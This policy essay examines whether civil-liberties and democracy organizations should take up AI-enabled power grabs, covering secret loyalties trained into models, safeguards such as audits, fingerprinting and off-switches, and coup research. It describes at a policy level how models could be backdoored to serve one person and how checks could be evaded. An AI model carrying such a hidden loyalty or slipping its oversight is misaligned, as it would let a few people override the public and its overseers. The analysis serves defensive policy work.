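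*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not settle whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted.

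Those are different questions because a survey participant can rate their concern about both surveillance and a future coup nine out of ten, while a legal organization has to divide limited staff time between them. If an organization with ten lawyers assigns one of them to AI-enabled coups, it loses a tenth of its capacity for other cases unless new money pays for a replacement.

Whether work on distant risks crowds out work on present harms depends largely on where the money comes from. Voting-rights cases lose no funding when a foundation that only funds work on advanced AI pays for a new post at a civil-liberties group, but they do if a general democracy funder pays for it by moving a grant that supported them. Even new money can set back work on present harms if its recipients hire away the few staff who understand both AI and public law, or take up the time a legislative committee has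 for AI.

Maréchal's account of effective altruist funding shows why people suspect that it crowds out other work, but heavy funding for one cause does not prove that another cause lost money. Grant records, staff time and caseloads from before and after such funding arrived would be better evidence than opinion surveys.

Membership organizations also have a practical reason to start with present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. What moves the public may differ from what matters most, but a group that depends on members and small donations cannot ignore this result. The study does not settle how a message about AI and abuse of office would perform.

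### What present-harms work would and would not prevent

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI can increase larger risks. It proposes ways this could happen but doesn't estimate how likely they are. The connection to AI-enabled power grabs is strongest in surveillance and the removal of human officials.

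A leader who wants to suppress his opponents needs to know who they are, however advanced his AI is. Morgenbesser writes that DOGE breached sensitive databases and private medical records. Rules that keep such records separate, and that stop agencies from evading this separation by buying data, would hinder human investigators today and AI systems later.

Defending civil servants addresses the newer risk even more directly, because a government that wants to remove people who might refuse an order can fire them as well as automate their jobs. Carrier and Carothers report that soon after taking office, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate wrongdoing inside federal agencies. His administration also made it easier to fire federal workers. Nearly 20 percent of the federal workforce left in the first 18 months of his second term, according to Beauchamp, who says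 Trump gained control of the bureaucracy partly by pushing out people who might resist.

The midterms showed how much the remaining officials can matter. In *After the 'blue wave,' what is the state of American democracy?* (Willard, 2026), the political scientist Robert Shapiro credited election workers' dedication and the states' control over elections with helping to protect the vote. A lawsuit that keeps such people in their jobs also lets them refuse an unlawful order.

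Secret loyalties are much harder to address this way. Work on present harms usually starts with an injury, such as a wrongful arrest or a denied benefit, and traces it back to the system responsible. A secretly loyal system might injure nobody until its beneficiary needed it. An audit for bias, which compares how a system treats different groups, could find nothing wrong with it. AI Now wants regulation to cover the entire life of an AI system, which could include the training process where someone would plant a loyalty, but regulators would still have to know to look for one.

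Another gap is misuse by company insiders. Antitrust, tax and privacy laws mainly limit what a company can do to competitors, customers and the public. They do little to stop a chief executive from misusing the company's AI without the board or staff knowing. Breaking up the company would reduce the power of any one executive, but each successor company would still have someone in charge of training its AI.

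Campaigns against biased or inaccurate weapons can miss the risk that automated armed forces could be used in a coup. They focus on how a system treats the people it targets, but a coup depends on whose orders the system follows, so even an accurate and unbiased robot soldier could help carry one out.

Some remedies for corporate power could make a power grab by the government easier. Gil Durán, who has written a book about Silicon Valley and democracy, told Truthout, a left-wing news site, that the federal government should take AI out of private hands, since it would never have let companies build and sell nuclear bombs. Truthout points out that this argument requires believing the industry's claims about how powerful AI is. Durán also recognizes that public control would be a problem if another far-right president took office. That president would then control the strongest AI systems,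 as in Forethought's martial-law scenario.

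## The case for leaving the work to specialists for now

Some people who fear AI-enabled power grabs don't want a rush of newcomers into the field. One reason is Durán's problem, that taking AI away from companies would hand it to whoever is president. They worry that a clumsy campaign could make a power grab more likely. They also think many of the most important safeguards are technical, and that only people inside AI companies can build them.

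80,000 Hours makes the fullest case for caution. It gives extreme power concentration its highest priority rating but advises most people only to keep the risk in mind for now. Nobody knows what works, because so few people have tried to reduce the risk. There are also few jobs, and 80,000 Hours has no project to which it would confidently send large numbers of people. However, it thinks working on the risk is probably the best option for anyone well placed to help.

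This is career advice for individuals, and 80,000 Hours does not say what the ACLU or Transparency International should do. It is reasonable to apply the advice to them, since a large organization can do more damage with a bad plan than one person can. But the exception would apply to them too. A lawyer who has spent years litigating over secret surveillance programs may be better placed to work on government AI contracts than most people in the dedicated field.

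### Could publicity make a power grab more likely?

A campaign against power grabs might give someone the idea of attempting one. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar gave the deliberately crude example of a detailed handbook of new ways to stage a coup with AI, which nobody should publish. The harm depends on what the reader already knows. Hadshar, who is not a technical specialist, doubts she would spot a clever technical route that the head of an AI company had missed, but she might notice something that had not occurred to a head of state in a country with little AI.

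This is a good reason for researchers to leave out operational detail, but advocates seldom need any. A group can ask a legislature to protect whistleblowers at AI companies without explaining how to take control of military robots. The general idea is also already public, since Forethought published its scenarios in April 2025.

80,000 Hours also fears a scramble for power. If every powerful person believes that the others are trying to consolidate their positions, each has a reason to move first. The profile gives no historical example, but Davidson described how a plot would develop in an April 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He expects someone who already has power to keep adding to it, and to consider seizing control only very late, rather than sit down and plan the conquest of the United States. His account makes the worry more plausible, because fear of a rival would make each step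 easier to justify.

Silence is dangerous too, because people can't unite against a threat they have never heard of. Davidson thinks a takeover probably won't happen, mainly because power is still widely shared and people can see the danger coming and unite against it.

The most practical worry is that publicity will harden opposition to the safeguards. People who stand to gain from concentrated power would resist them anyway, but others might join in once the issue became partisan. Hadshar fears that careless work would lead people to oppose the safeguards because they see them as left-wing or right-wing. Davidson thinks raising awareness is unambiguously good for some causes but not this one, because of the risk of polarization. For example, legislators from both parties might support a bill requiring military AI to refuse unlawful orders. But if its sponsors presented it as a defense against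 the sitting president, his party would have a reason to vote against it. Groups that are already suing his administration could create this problem just by endorsing the bill, however nonpartisan they try to be.

Both researchers suggest choosing words carefully. Hadshar first wrote her profile about AI-enabled coups, then changed the subject to extreme power concentration, partly because she had come to care more about other routes to it and partly because a duller title was less likely to start a political fight. Davidson says advocates can often defend the safeguards without mentioning a seizure of power. One such safeguard is publishing a model specification, the document that sets out how a developer wants an AI system to behave. Davidson compares this to listing the ingredients on food.

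However, a legislator who hears only mild language may think model specifications are a consumer issue and write a law that covers only consumer products. That law would miss the systems a company uses internally, which are the ones a chief executive could most easily misuse. At least some of the people drafting the law need to know the full argument, even if they leave it out of their press releases.

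80,000 Hours also recommends work that is of little use to a would-be dictator, preferring transparency measures and audits to detailed descriptions of how someone might seize power. This preference favors existing organizations, since many already campaign for disclosure and outside inspection.

### When a check on one actor strengthens another

Even a quiet, well-written safeguard can do harm if it takes power from one potential usurper and gives it to another. Government oversight of AI companies is the standard example. Forethought suggests regulation could require companies to get approval before certain dangerous developments or deployments. Suppose Congress creates an agency to give that approval and lets its inspectors examine training data, code and records of internal use. A chief executive who wants to plant a secret loyalty in a model must then get past inspectors he does not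 employ.

But the president appoints the head of the agency. Suppose he chooses an ally, and a company then refuses to sell the army an AI system that would obey the president without legal limits. The agency can delay approval of that company's next model and quickly approve one from a more obliging rival. Without the law, the company would have lost one contract by refusing, but now it could lose its whole business. The law has therefore made a self-coup easier, even though it has made a corporate coup harder.

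Audits can have a similar effect. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a well-meaning company might build a secret loyalty into the systems it sells to the government, so that the company could switch them off if officials tried to use them to seize power. An audit that found the loyalty would remove a check on the government. The loss would be small if something else could provide the same check.

A hidden switch is a poor safeguard because a chief executive who wanted power could use it to disarm the state. Forethought instead proposes that autonomous weapons have an open, hard-coded remote off-switch under human control. Davidson suggested to 80,000 Hours that a trusted body outside the usual chain of command, such as the judiciary or part of Congress, could hold it. Who may use such a switch, and on what evidence, is both a constitutional and an engineering question.

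Hadshar sees no robust answer if the choice between companies and the government can't be avoided. She told 80,000 Hours that people disagree about whether they would rather have the US government or Google as dictator of the world. Those who choose Google expect it to be more competent, while those who choose the government value representation and the stronger checks on its power. She compares the problem to writing the US Constitution, where every new check needs its own check until the system seems balanced.

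Forethought tries to avoid the choice by dividing authority. Contracts could give both the company and the government a veto over especially dangerous projects, and legislative committees and courts could share oversight. In the example above, Congress could require the inspectors to report to members of both parties, limit the grounds for refusing approval, and let companies appeal to a court. The president's ally could still cause delays, but he would find it harder to hide his reasons.

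Access to AI can be divided too. Davidson gave 80,000 Hours the example of letting 100 company employees and 100 members of each party in Congress use the strongest strategic systems, along with people in the executive, the intelligence services and the judiciary. He also wants more than one developer, so that they can check each other's systems for secret loyalties, but thinks two or three would be enough.

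A leader could also use the risk as a pretext, claiming that the head of an AI company was plotting a coup and then installing his own allies to supervise or run the company. He might believe the claim, since people who fear that the other side will seize power often want more power themselves. This is a reason to oppose any safeguard that lets a president choose who runs an AI company. It is a weaker reason to keep quiet about the risk, because a president who wanted control could cite national security or competition with China instead.

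Spreading power more widely can increase other dangers. 80,000 Hours notes that a single developer would have no competitors pushing it to neglect safety, and that fewer people could misuse AI to make biological weapons if only one actor had the necessary systems. A civil-liberties group that campaigned for the widest possible access could do harm without realizing it. Campaigning for audits is safer, since audits can reveal tampering by people or by AI systems. A group new to the subject would need specialist advice to tell the safer measures from the riskier ones, but it could get that advice without leaving the work to specialists.

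### Are the decisive safeguards inside the laboratories?

When 80,000 Hours asked Davidson where people should work on the problem, he recommended the leading AI developers. These companies would implement most of the technical defenses that Forethought proposes, which include training models to refuse to help with a coup, monitoring requests as they come in, and reviewing usage records for plots split into innocent-looking pieces.

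Secret loyalties need further defenses that an outside lawyer cannot provide. A plotter could either train a secret loyalty into a model or swap a clean model for a compromised one after the audit. To prevent the training, the company could divide development among several teams and have more than one person review all the code. To detect a swap, it could record a digital fingerprint of the finished model and check regularly that the model still matched it. A team of employees would also play the plotters and try to defeat the whole system.

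However, the company's own leaders are among the people these defenses most need to stop. Forethought wants security that would hold even against senior executives, who may not be eager to pay for it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson, worried that only companies that were never going to misbehave would adopt such controls. Davidson replied that executives might accept them early on, when they seemed like an ordinary precaution, and that they could become legal requirements once enough companies had them. Engineers can't make the controls they build compulsory without legislation.

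Davidson's example of corporate wrongdoing also shows what outsiders can contribute. Volkswagen installed software that detected emissions tests and reduced a car's pollution until the test was over. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, helped expose the scheme by commissioning researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions on the road. The researchers could get the cars without Volkswagen's help, but outsiders can't test a model that an AI company uses only internally unless the company agrees or the law requires it to give access.

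### The cost of waiting

In April 2025, Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a leading developer could easily face a significant risk of an intelligence explosion within a couple of years. During an intelligence explosion, AI systems that do AI research improve their successors very quickly. Someone could plant secret loyalties in that period, though the power grab itself might come years later. Davidson also distinguishes the moment a leader gains absolute power from the earlier point when nobody can realistically stop him. As an illustration, he suggested that a leader who weakened democracy gradually might need ten years to secure absolute power but pass the point of no return after four.

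Laws and lawsuits are slow by comparison. After Snowden revealed the bulk collection of phone records, the ACLU's challenge took about two years to win in an appeals court. Forethought wants work on the rules to start now because dangerous capabilities could arrive quickly, and because it is hard to write rules that prevent coups without making AI much less useful.

Organizations still have some reason to wait. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that power grabs might come at the end of a long, messy process, when today's ideas for protecting the US government no longer apply. By then, AI systems might also help people find better solutions. The proposals are new, too. Davidson said in his interview that his co-author Lukas Finnveden had been working on the problem the longest, and full time for less than a year. An organization that staked its reputation on one of these proposals could find a year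 later that the specialists had abandoned it.

These reasons are stronger for some kinds of work than for others. Whistleblower protection and disclosure laws take a long time to pass, give a plotter few ideas, and would be useful even if the more extreme scenarios never happened, so existing organizations have little reason to delay work on them. Detailed research into how someone might seize power is easier to misuse, so the case for leaving it to a few careful specialists is much stronger.

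### Four disputed questions

People who want to enlist existing organizations, people who put present harms first and people who favor caution disagree on four main questions.

Those who put present harms first can argue that the existing work of democracy and civil-liberties organizations already covers the risk, because limits on surveillance and protections for civil servants take away tools that a future usurper would need. Hadshar doubts that such work will lead to safeguards designed for AI.

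They also disagree about whether existing knowledge and tools apply to AI-enabled power grabs. Scholars of coups have studied plots that depended on human soldiers, and litigators usually need a client who has been harmed. A plot that relies on machines as soldiers and is hidden in a model's training may involve neither. Supporters of enlistment point to contracts, disclosure and oversight, where the necessary legal skills already exist.

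Even useful skills will not help if the groups do not apply them to this risk. A broad mandate allows an organization to work on it, but its current clients, members and funders may all want it to do something else.

Finally, it is unclear whether these groups and the specialists can work together. Specialists who fear polarization may not want partners who are suing the president, and those partners may distrust specialists whose funding and ideas come from the effective altruist movement, which Maréchal criticizes.

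## What these organizations work on now and how much room they have

Hadshar doubts that democracy and civil-liberties groups will take up the problem of AI-enabled power grabs on their own. Their current work mostly supports her view, since much of it concerns surveillance, elections and automated decisions about individuals. However, two legal organizations with very different politics, Protect Democracy and the Rutherford Institute, have already warned that software could replace officials who might refuse an unlawful order.

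### Protect Democracy's AI lab

Protect Democracy's AI for Democracy Action Lab has two programs. The first supports civic tools that use AI. The lab plans to work with nonprofits and state and local governments to find promising uses, speed up development, and share lessons from successes and failures. The second develops policy. Its staff offer nonpartisan advice to technology platforms and regulators, and they want rules for data and AI to reflect constitutional principles such as checks and balances and the right to privacy.

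Work on power grabs fits best in the policy program, but it competes with other topics there. The lab also worries about surveillance and propaganda, and suggests that the biggest threat to democracy may be the loss of trust and a shared sense of reality.

Protect Democracy's warning about the "long chain of people" a repressive president needs also covers the procedures that slow him down and expose his reasons. The group considers these obstacles far from foolproof but thinks they provide some resistance. It asks readers to imagine a government that eliminates both the people and the procedures as inefficient, pretending that AI can replace them.

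If the replacement is only a pretense, the danger does not depend on very capable AI. A leader could remove a check on surveillance by replacing the lawyers who review requests with a system that is bad at legal analysis and approves nearly every request. Forethought's scenarios require AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials, so Protect Democracy's could happen sooner. But a leader with incompetent software would still need people to make arrests and keep the government running.

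The lab would rather give officials AI tools that help them analyze information and make their own judgments. People could then still refuse an order, but a tool with a secret loyalty could mislead them about the facts while the decision remained formally theirs.

Protect Democracy's lawsuits deal with more immediate problems. According to its *Technology, data & democracy*, the group and its partners sued in July 2025 over the US Department of Agriculture's demand that states and outside vendors hand over personal data on tens of millions of people who receive federal help buying food. Protect Democracy saw the demand as part of an effort to combine separate government records in one AI-enabled database, which officials could use for domestic surveillance. The administration agreed to pause the demand after the suit, but a pause is weaker protection than a court ruling because the government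 can lift it.

In another case, Protect Democracy represents the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members study technology's effects on society. The suit challenges an immigration policy that targets technology researchers, advocates and people who work on platform safety. The suit could help protect outsiders who examine what AI companies do, but it doesn't address their access to the companies' systems.

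The group also runs VoteShield, software that checks public voter databases for unusual changes, such as a sudden wave of canceled registrations. The group cites a 2024 Wisconsin law as a model. The law requires political advertisements to disclose AI-generated audio and images. In 2023, the group predicted that generative AI would worsen existing threats to the 2024 elections but was unlikely to create new kinds of threat.

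The later warning about replacing officials concerns a much bigger change than deceptive advertisements, and the group's projects do not yet address it directly. The most closely related work is its advice to state and federal policymakers on AI rules that anticipate abuse. A project on agency contracts for AI that replaces staff would be a modest next step.

### A similar warning from the Rutherford Institute

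The Rutherford Institute is a civil-liberties organization in Virginia, founded in 1982 by the lawyer John Whitehead. It approaches the subject with a libertarian distrust of government. In the 1990s, it supported Paula Jones's sexual harassment suit against President Bill Clinton.

In their October 2026 essay *AI Authoritarianism*, Whitehead and Whitehead argue that automating the government removes people who can hesitate, object, refuse and blow the whistle. They note that the federal workforce has shrunk by more than 270,000 since Trump returned to office. Over the same period, the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, has told agencies to "eliminate, optimize and automate" their work. The administration has also launched America.gov, an AI-powered site through which people will eventually deal with federal agencies.

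Like Forethought, the Whiteheads point out that a shortage of staff has limited what the government can do to people. They also defend some kinds of inefficiency. Search warrants, trials and appeals take time and involve people, and the Constitution requires them partly to put obstacles in the government's way.

The essay's figures show that the government is losing workers while it adopts AI, but not that AI is doing the departed workers' jobs. The reductions came from hiring freezes, deferred resignations, early retirements and layoffs. A website for government paperwork also does far less than an automated police force would have to do. The essay is more convincing as an account of where present policies could lead than as evidence that the government can already do without people who might refuse.

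The Rutherford Institute had already considered a more extreme danger in *The Rise of the Immortal Dictator*, published in January 2025, which opens with Elon Musk's warning about a small group that controls superintelligent AI. In November 2026, after a series of computer failures at banks, airlines and technology companies, Whitehead and Whitehead (2026) returned to the theme in *The End of Man*, arguing that the real danger is the people who control the machines.

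Agreement between these two groups could matter politically. Protect Democracy is suing the Trump administration, so Trump's supporters can dismiss its warnings as partisan. They would find that harder with the other group, which helped with a lawsuit against Clinton, although its recent essays are just as critical of Trump.

### How the other groups' work compares

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has defended privacy and free speech online since 1990. The Brennan Center for Justice is a law and policy institute at New York University, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) is a policy organization in Washington. The table sorts examples of work on AI and related technology by subject.

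| Subject | Examples |
|---|---|
| Surveillance | ACLU suit against the facial-recognition company Clearview AI (2020 to 2022); EFF's Atlas of Surveillance, a map of police technology; Protect Democracy's suit over food-assistance data |
| Elections | Brennan Center's series on AI and elections; CDT's 2024 test of chatbots' answers to questions about voting with a disability; Protect Democracy's VoteShield |
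| Automated decisions | ACLU of Idaho's challenge to a formula that set disabled people's Medicaid budgets; CDT's work on hiring software and disability discrimination |
| Corporate power | EFF's campaigns to make it easier for users to leave dominant platforms; Transparency International's tracking of corporate lobbying in Brussels |
| Seizure of power | Protect Democracy's warning about the "long chain of people"; the Rutherford Institute's essays |

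Several of these projects are years old, so they are better evidence of the groups' skills than of their priorities in late 2026. Organizations as large as the ACLU may also have staff who think about power grabs, even if the organization has no public campaign on them. Some civil-liberties groups took up a more closely related issue in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over military use of AI.

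The surveillance work has the most obvious connection to power grabs, but it can leave the government's own use of a system largely untouched. The ACLU's 2022 settlement with Clearview barred the company from selling its database of faces to most private businesses nationwide, but police outside Illinois could remain customers. Although the settlement was a real gain for privacy, it did little to limit what a president could do with the same technology.

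A group can work on part of the problem of AI-enabled power grabs without mentioning coups. In February 2025, EFF and other lawyers sued on behalf of federal employees and their unions to stop DOGE from accessing government personnel records. EFF brought it as a privacy case, but personnel records could also help a leader decide which officials to remove.

Transparency International may have the most useful definition. Its 2022 working paper by Nils Köbis and colleagues describes corrupt AI as the abuse of AI systems by people with public power for private gain. That would cover a president who had military AI trained to obey him personally, or an official who planted a secret loyalty in an AI system, but not a company executive who did the same thing, because he holds no public office. Anti-corruption groups already investigate private bribery, so they may be willing to extend the definition.

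### What people in the field worry about

For the Packard Foundation, Michelle Shevin, Kelly Born and Fiona Kirby interviewed 40 funders, researchers, advocates, technologists and policy experts in the summer and fall of 2025. Fewer than 10 percent prioritized "superintelligent" and "runaway" AI. Most worried more about how much decision-making people and institutions were already handing over to much less capable systems.

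The result probably understates interest in power grabs. The researchers say their sample leaned heavily toward funders concerned with nearer-term risks. And someone who feared that a president would misuse AI might not choose "runaway" AI as a priority. One interviewee worried that a narrow, relatively homogeneous group would use AI to concentrate power and reduce the agency of most other Americans, but described this as a nearer-term concern.

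Another interviewee complained of a "missing middle". In their view, the people who expect AI to change everything work on existential risk, while the people who work on ethics and fairness mostly think AI isn't very good. AI-enabled power grabs fall between the two groups because they involve both very capable AI and ordinary human ambition. The Packard Foundation researchers see a possible bridge between the groups in gradual disempowerment, the theory that people could lose influence step by step as they hand more decisions to AI.

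Few interviewees raised national security unprompted. When discussing AI and unequal power, some interviewees feared that dangerous abilities would spread too widely. One thought private individuals might be able to control swarms of autonomous drones within two years, and wanted to strengthen the nation-state against such individuals. Forethought mainly fears the opposite, that too few people will control such abilities. A funder who acted only on that interviewee's concern could end up funding policies that help a future usurper.

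The Packard Foundation report also includes a directory of more than 130 organizations, mainly in the United States, under headings such as elections, labor, privacy and systemic risk. None refers to the seizure of power. One of the closest entries is the Center for Constitutional Democracy at UC Law San Francisco, whose priorities include threats to constitutional rights and democratic institutions during rapid technological change. The directory relies on recommendations from interviewees and others close to the research, and its compilers say it is incomplete.

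The Carnegie Endowment's survey of the field, published in January 2026, helps explain why it has no common agenda. George and Klaus interviewed technologists, researchers and practitioners and reviewed published material. They call current projects on AI and democracy "diverse, fragmented, and boutique", and note that some relevant work is not labeled as democracy work. Public opinion gives groups a reason to concentrate on elections. In Carnegie's summer 2025 poll of Californians, 57 percent were very concerned about deepfakes and other AI-generated election content, and only 8 percent were very confident they could tell real content from fake.

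Outside the United States, surveillance seems to be the leading concern. CIVICUS's *AI-Enabled Human Rights Threats to Civil Society* draws on 293 responses to a survey of its members, interviews with seven experts and an online focus group. Of the survey respondents, 56 percent were concerned about AI surveillance online, 50 percent about surveillance in public places, 46 percent about AI-generated content and 43 percent about predictive policing, which uses data to forecast crime. Many of these people fear surveillance because they are its targets. Respondents described being afraid to organize, attend protests or communicate openly.

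CIVICUS's *2026 State of Civil Society Report* (2026) accuses technology oligarchs of aligning themselves with authoritarian and populist leaders, and describes a convergence of military, political and technological power. This comes close to the alliance that someone trying to seize power might need, although CIVICUS is describing present politics, not a plan to do without soldiers and officials.

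The *AI and Democracy Movements Project* at Harvard's Ash Center studies how protest movements could use AI for background research, mapping who holds power, predicting events and planning strategy. The project, whose staff include the civil-resistance scholar Erica Chenoweth, also aims to test whether using AI changes a movement's results. Its page lists aims but no finished studies, so it is too early to say whether AI gives movements an advantage. Governments will have many of the same tools, and usually more money to spend on them.

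### Tracking facial recognition in Brazil

Civil society in Brazil tracks government technology on a large scale. By April 2026, the monitoring project O Panóptico had documented 535 facial-recognition projects in public spaces, potentially affecting more than 97 million people, according to CIVICUS. Brazil's data-protection law does not apply when authorities process data for public safety, national defense or state security. A law professor in Rio de Janeiro told CIVICUS that city councils and mayors sign surveillance contracts without transparency or public consultation.

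O Panóptico shows that a civil society project can track hundreds of government purchases even where the law is weak. A similar project could record which agencies are buying AI to replace staff, who supplies it and which officials control it. It would have more trouble with military systems, because an army can keep its contracts secret and people can't see software in use the way they can see cameras on the street.

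Brazilian groups have also campaigned for stronger AI legislation. CIVICUS credits them with winning support for a bill based on human rights over a weaker, self-regulatory version that companies favored. Such a law would do little to prevent power grabs if it exempted the police and the armed forces, as Brazil's data-protection law largely does. Civil-liberties groups that negotiate AI laws should examine the security exemptions as closely as the rules for companies.

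### Technical skills

The Packard Foundation report concludes that many civil society groups lack the expertise and staff to use, monitor and evaluate AI systems, and that pro-democracy groups are struggling to keep up. It finds the same weakness in public agencies, newsrooms and labor organizations, which a civil-liberties group might otherwise turn to for help.

In CIVICUS's *Civil Society Deployment of AI*, 63 of the 293 survey respondents said their organizations did not use AI. More than half of the organizations using AI did so in very limited ways, mostly for research. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Adoption by Civil Society Organizations (CSOs) in Zambia* describes a survey of 61 groups, 44 percent of which used AI tools. Their difficulties included language barriers and a lack of money and training.

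These figures are only a rough guide to whether a group could work on preventing power grabs. A lawyer can challenge a government contract without using a chatbot, and daily chatbot use doesn't mean a group can search a model for a hidden objective. Most of the legal and legislative work requires someone who can tell a good technical argument from a bad one and knows which specialist to call.

European funders have found that even this level of skill is scarce. The European AI & Society Fund's *Closing the expertise gap* reports that too few organizations have the skills and capacity to question the technologies that affect the people they represent. The fund and Civitates, another philanthropic initiative, together support more than 80 organizations that work on technology in Europe, so they are well placed to judge, though they also have an interest in showing a need for more funding.

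A rule-of-law group with a specific technical question could turn to outside experts before hiring its own engineers. The Packard Foundation directory lists OCEAN, a network of algorithm auditors that provides expert analysis in lawsuits for people harmed by AI. It also lists METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and TechCongress, which has placed nearly 150 technologists in congressional offices since 2015. But these organizations have their own work to do, and they can't examine a secret system without access to it.

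### Money and political pressure

Outsiders can't easily tell how much these organizations spend on AI. US nonprofits report total revenue and spending in annual tax filings, but the filings seldom show how many lawyers work on AI. A large budget may be less flexible than it looks, because donors often restrict grants to particular projects.

Foundations often treat technology and democracy as separate subjects. One funder told the Packard Foundation researchers that technology grantmaking was "siloed" from pro-democracy work. Another interviewee said funders had long thought of democracy narrowly, as voting rights, voting technology and secure elections. A project on who controls the army's AI could struggle to get money from either kind of funder, since a democracy funder may find it too technical and a technology funder may think it belongs with constitutional lawyers.

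Some democracy groups have also lost money. In 2025, the Trump administration dismantled most of the US foreign aid agency, which had funded democracy programs in many countries. The National Endowment for Democracy sued that March, saying the administration was withholding money that Congress had approved for it. The cuts mainly affected groups abroad. Protect Democracy and the ACLU depend on private donors, so they are more exposed to shifts in donors' priorities than to decisions in Washington.

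Political pressure can still reach private donors. In September 2025, Trump signed a memorandum directing investigators to look into organizations and funders suspected of supporting political violence, and civil-liberties groups objected that officials could use it against lawful critics. He had also issued orders penalizing several large law firms. Judges struck down the orders that four firms challenged, but nine other firms made agreements with the administration that included free legal work for causes it supported. Nonprofits often rely on large firms for extra lawyers, so they may find less help for cases against the government.

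This pressure could make organizations more willing to work on AI-enabled power grabs, because it gives them a direct interest in preventing a leader from acquiring obedient AI investigators. But it also forces them to spend time and money on their own defense, and could make a cautious board reluctant to approve a project that seems to accuse the president of planning a coup.

### The midterms and after

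The larger groups already spend much of their time suing the government. The ACLU took more than 400 legal actions against the first Trump administration. In 2026, the midterms added disputes over who could vote and how officials would count ballots. Election lawyers can't put these cases aside to study military AI, because a ruling after election day may be too late to help the voters who needed it.

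Some organizations are under more pressure than others. Election-protection groups are busiest in the months around a national vote, and much of their work eases once officials certify the results. Litigators who defend civil servants or challenge data collection got little relief from the midterms because the same administration remains in office. Anti-corruption groups follow procurement and disclosure all year and may find it easiest to add AI contracts to their existing work.

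The Democrats' victory will let their committee chairs hold hearings and demand documents about the government's use of AI from January 2027, and the chairs will want help from outside lawyers and policy experts. Helping them is a good opportunity to press for disclosure rules, but it will occupy some of the few people at these organizations who understand both AI and public law. For election groups, 2027 still looks like a better time to start than 2026 was, but preparations for the next presidential election will soon take up their staff again.

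## What research on coups offers, and whether it holds when AI replaces soldiers and officials

Scholars who study coups don't have clients or election deadlines, so they may find it easier than litigators to take up AI-enabled power grabs. They also know a great deal about how a few people can take over a state. But nearly all of that knowledge comes from coups whose plotters needed other people, usually soldiers, to join them or at least not interfere. Some of the findings should still hold when AI systems do those people's jobs, but others probably won't.

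### How a small force can win

The best-known explanation of why some coups succeed and others fail comes from *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. The book draws on records of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of them successful, and on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Seven of its eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and the eighth is the failed Soviet coup of August 1991.

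*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) describes two older theories that Singh rejects. One treats a coup as a battle that the stronger or more skillful side wins, and the other treats it as an election in which officers back the side they agree with. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed told him their politics had little to do with which side they chose. They wanted to be on the winning side and didn't want their soldiers to die for a lost cause.

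Singh therefore sees a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes him. In an invented example, two commanders disagree about who should govern, but neither wants to fight the other. The first scores 2 if both back the government, 1 if both back the plotters, and 0 if they take opposite sides. If he thinks the other will join the plotters with probability q, he can expect to score 2(1 − q) by backing the government and q by joining the plot. He joins once q passes two-thirds, even though he prefers the government. If taking opposite sides would be disastrous and scores −4 instead of 0, he joins once q passes about 55 percent. The example shows how fear of civil war can help whichever side seems to be winning.

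Plotters may need only a small part of the army to create that impression. Davidson, who relies heavily on Singh's book, explained on AXRP how someone with a tenth of the army could win. The plotter's troops would storm key buildings and threaten senior commanders into silence, and he would announce on the radio that the army was behind him. Most soldiers might prefer the old government, but they couldn't safely find out how many others agreed.

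Generals have an advantage here. Davidson says a common tactic is to call the senior officers together, tell them that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. The success rates fit this explanation. Hale (2018) reports Singh's figures in *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July*, and Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) provide newer ones in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*.

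| Leaders of the attempt | Share that succeeded | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Generals | almost 70% | Singh, 1950–2000 |
| Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels | just over 40% | Singh, 1950–2000 |
| Lower ranks | under 30% | Singh, 1950–2000 |
| Officers in the political elite | 76.4% | Albrecht and colleagues, 1950–2017 |
| Officers outside the political elite | 29% | Albrecht and colleagues, 1950–2017 |

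Singh classifies plotters by rank, while Albrecht and colleagues ask whether they were already political insiders. They count Gamal Abdel Nasser's 1954 coup in Egypt as an elite coup because he sat in the ruling junta, although he was only a colonel. Insiders succeed much more often under either definition. This is worrying because the most likely perpetrators of AI-enabled power grabs are heads of state, senior officials and company leaders.

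Plotters choose when to act, so the success rate of coups doesn't show how easy they are. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk of execution, which would explain why about half of coups succeed even as attempts become rarer. If he is right, AI that made coups easier might lead to more attempts without changing the share that succeed.

### Gabon in 2019 and 2023

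Two coups against the same president show how much the plotters' rank and message can matter. On 7 January 2019, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang tried to overthrow President Ali Bongo of Gabon, who had fallen ill abroad the previous October. Obiang's group was little known and low-ranking. According to The Conversation's *The coup in Gabon surprised everyone*, Singh thought the plotters had weakened their credibility by admitting to limited support when they asked soldiers and the public to join them. The wider army did not follow, and the attempt quickly failed.

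On 30 August 2023, senior officers commanding the Republican Guard, the force that was supposed to protect President Bongo, put him under house arrest. They made General Brice Oligui Nguema head of a transitional government, according to Grey Dynamics' *Gabon Coup*. Officials had just declared Bongo the winner of a disputed election, so his unpopularity may have helped the officers as much as their seniority did.

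### Do beliefs and crowds matter?

Singh concludes that ideology has little effect on who wins a coup, and that street protests are unlikely to stop one that is otherwise succeeding. If Singh is right, democracy groups can contribute little once a coup begins, because they work mainly through public opinion and mobilization.

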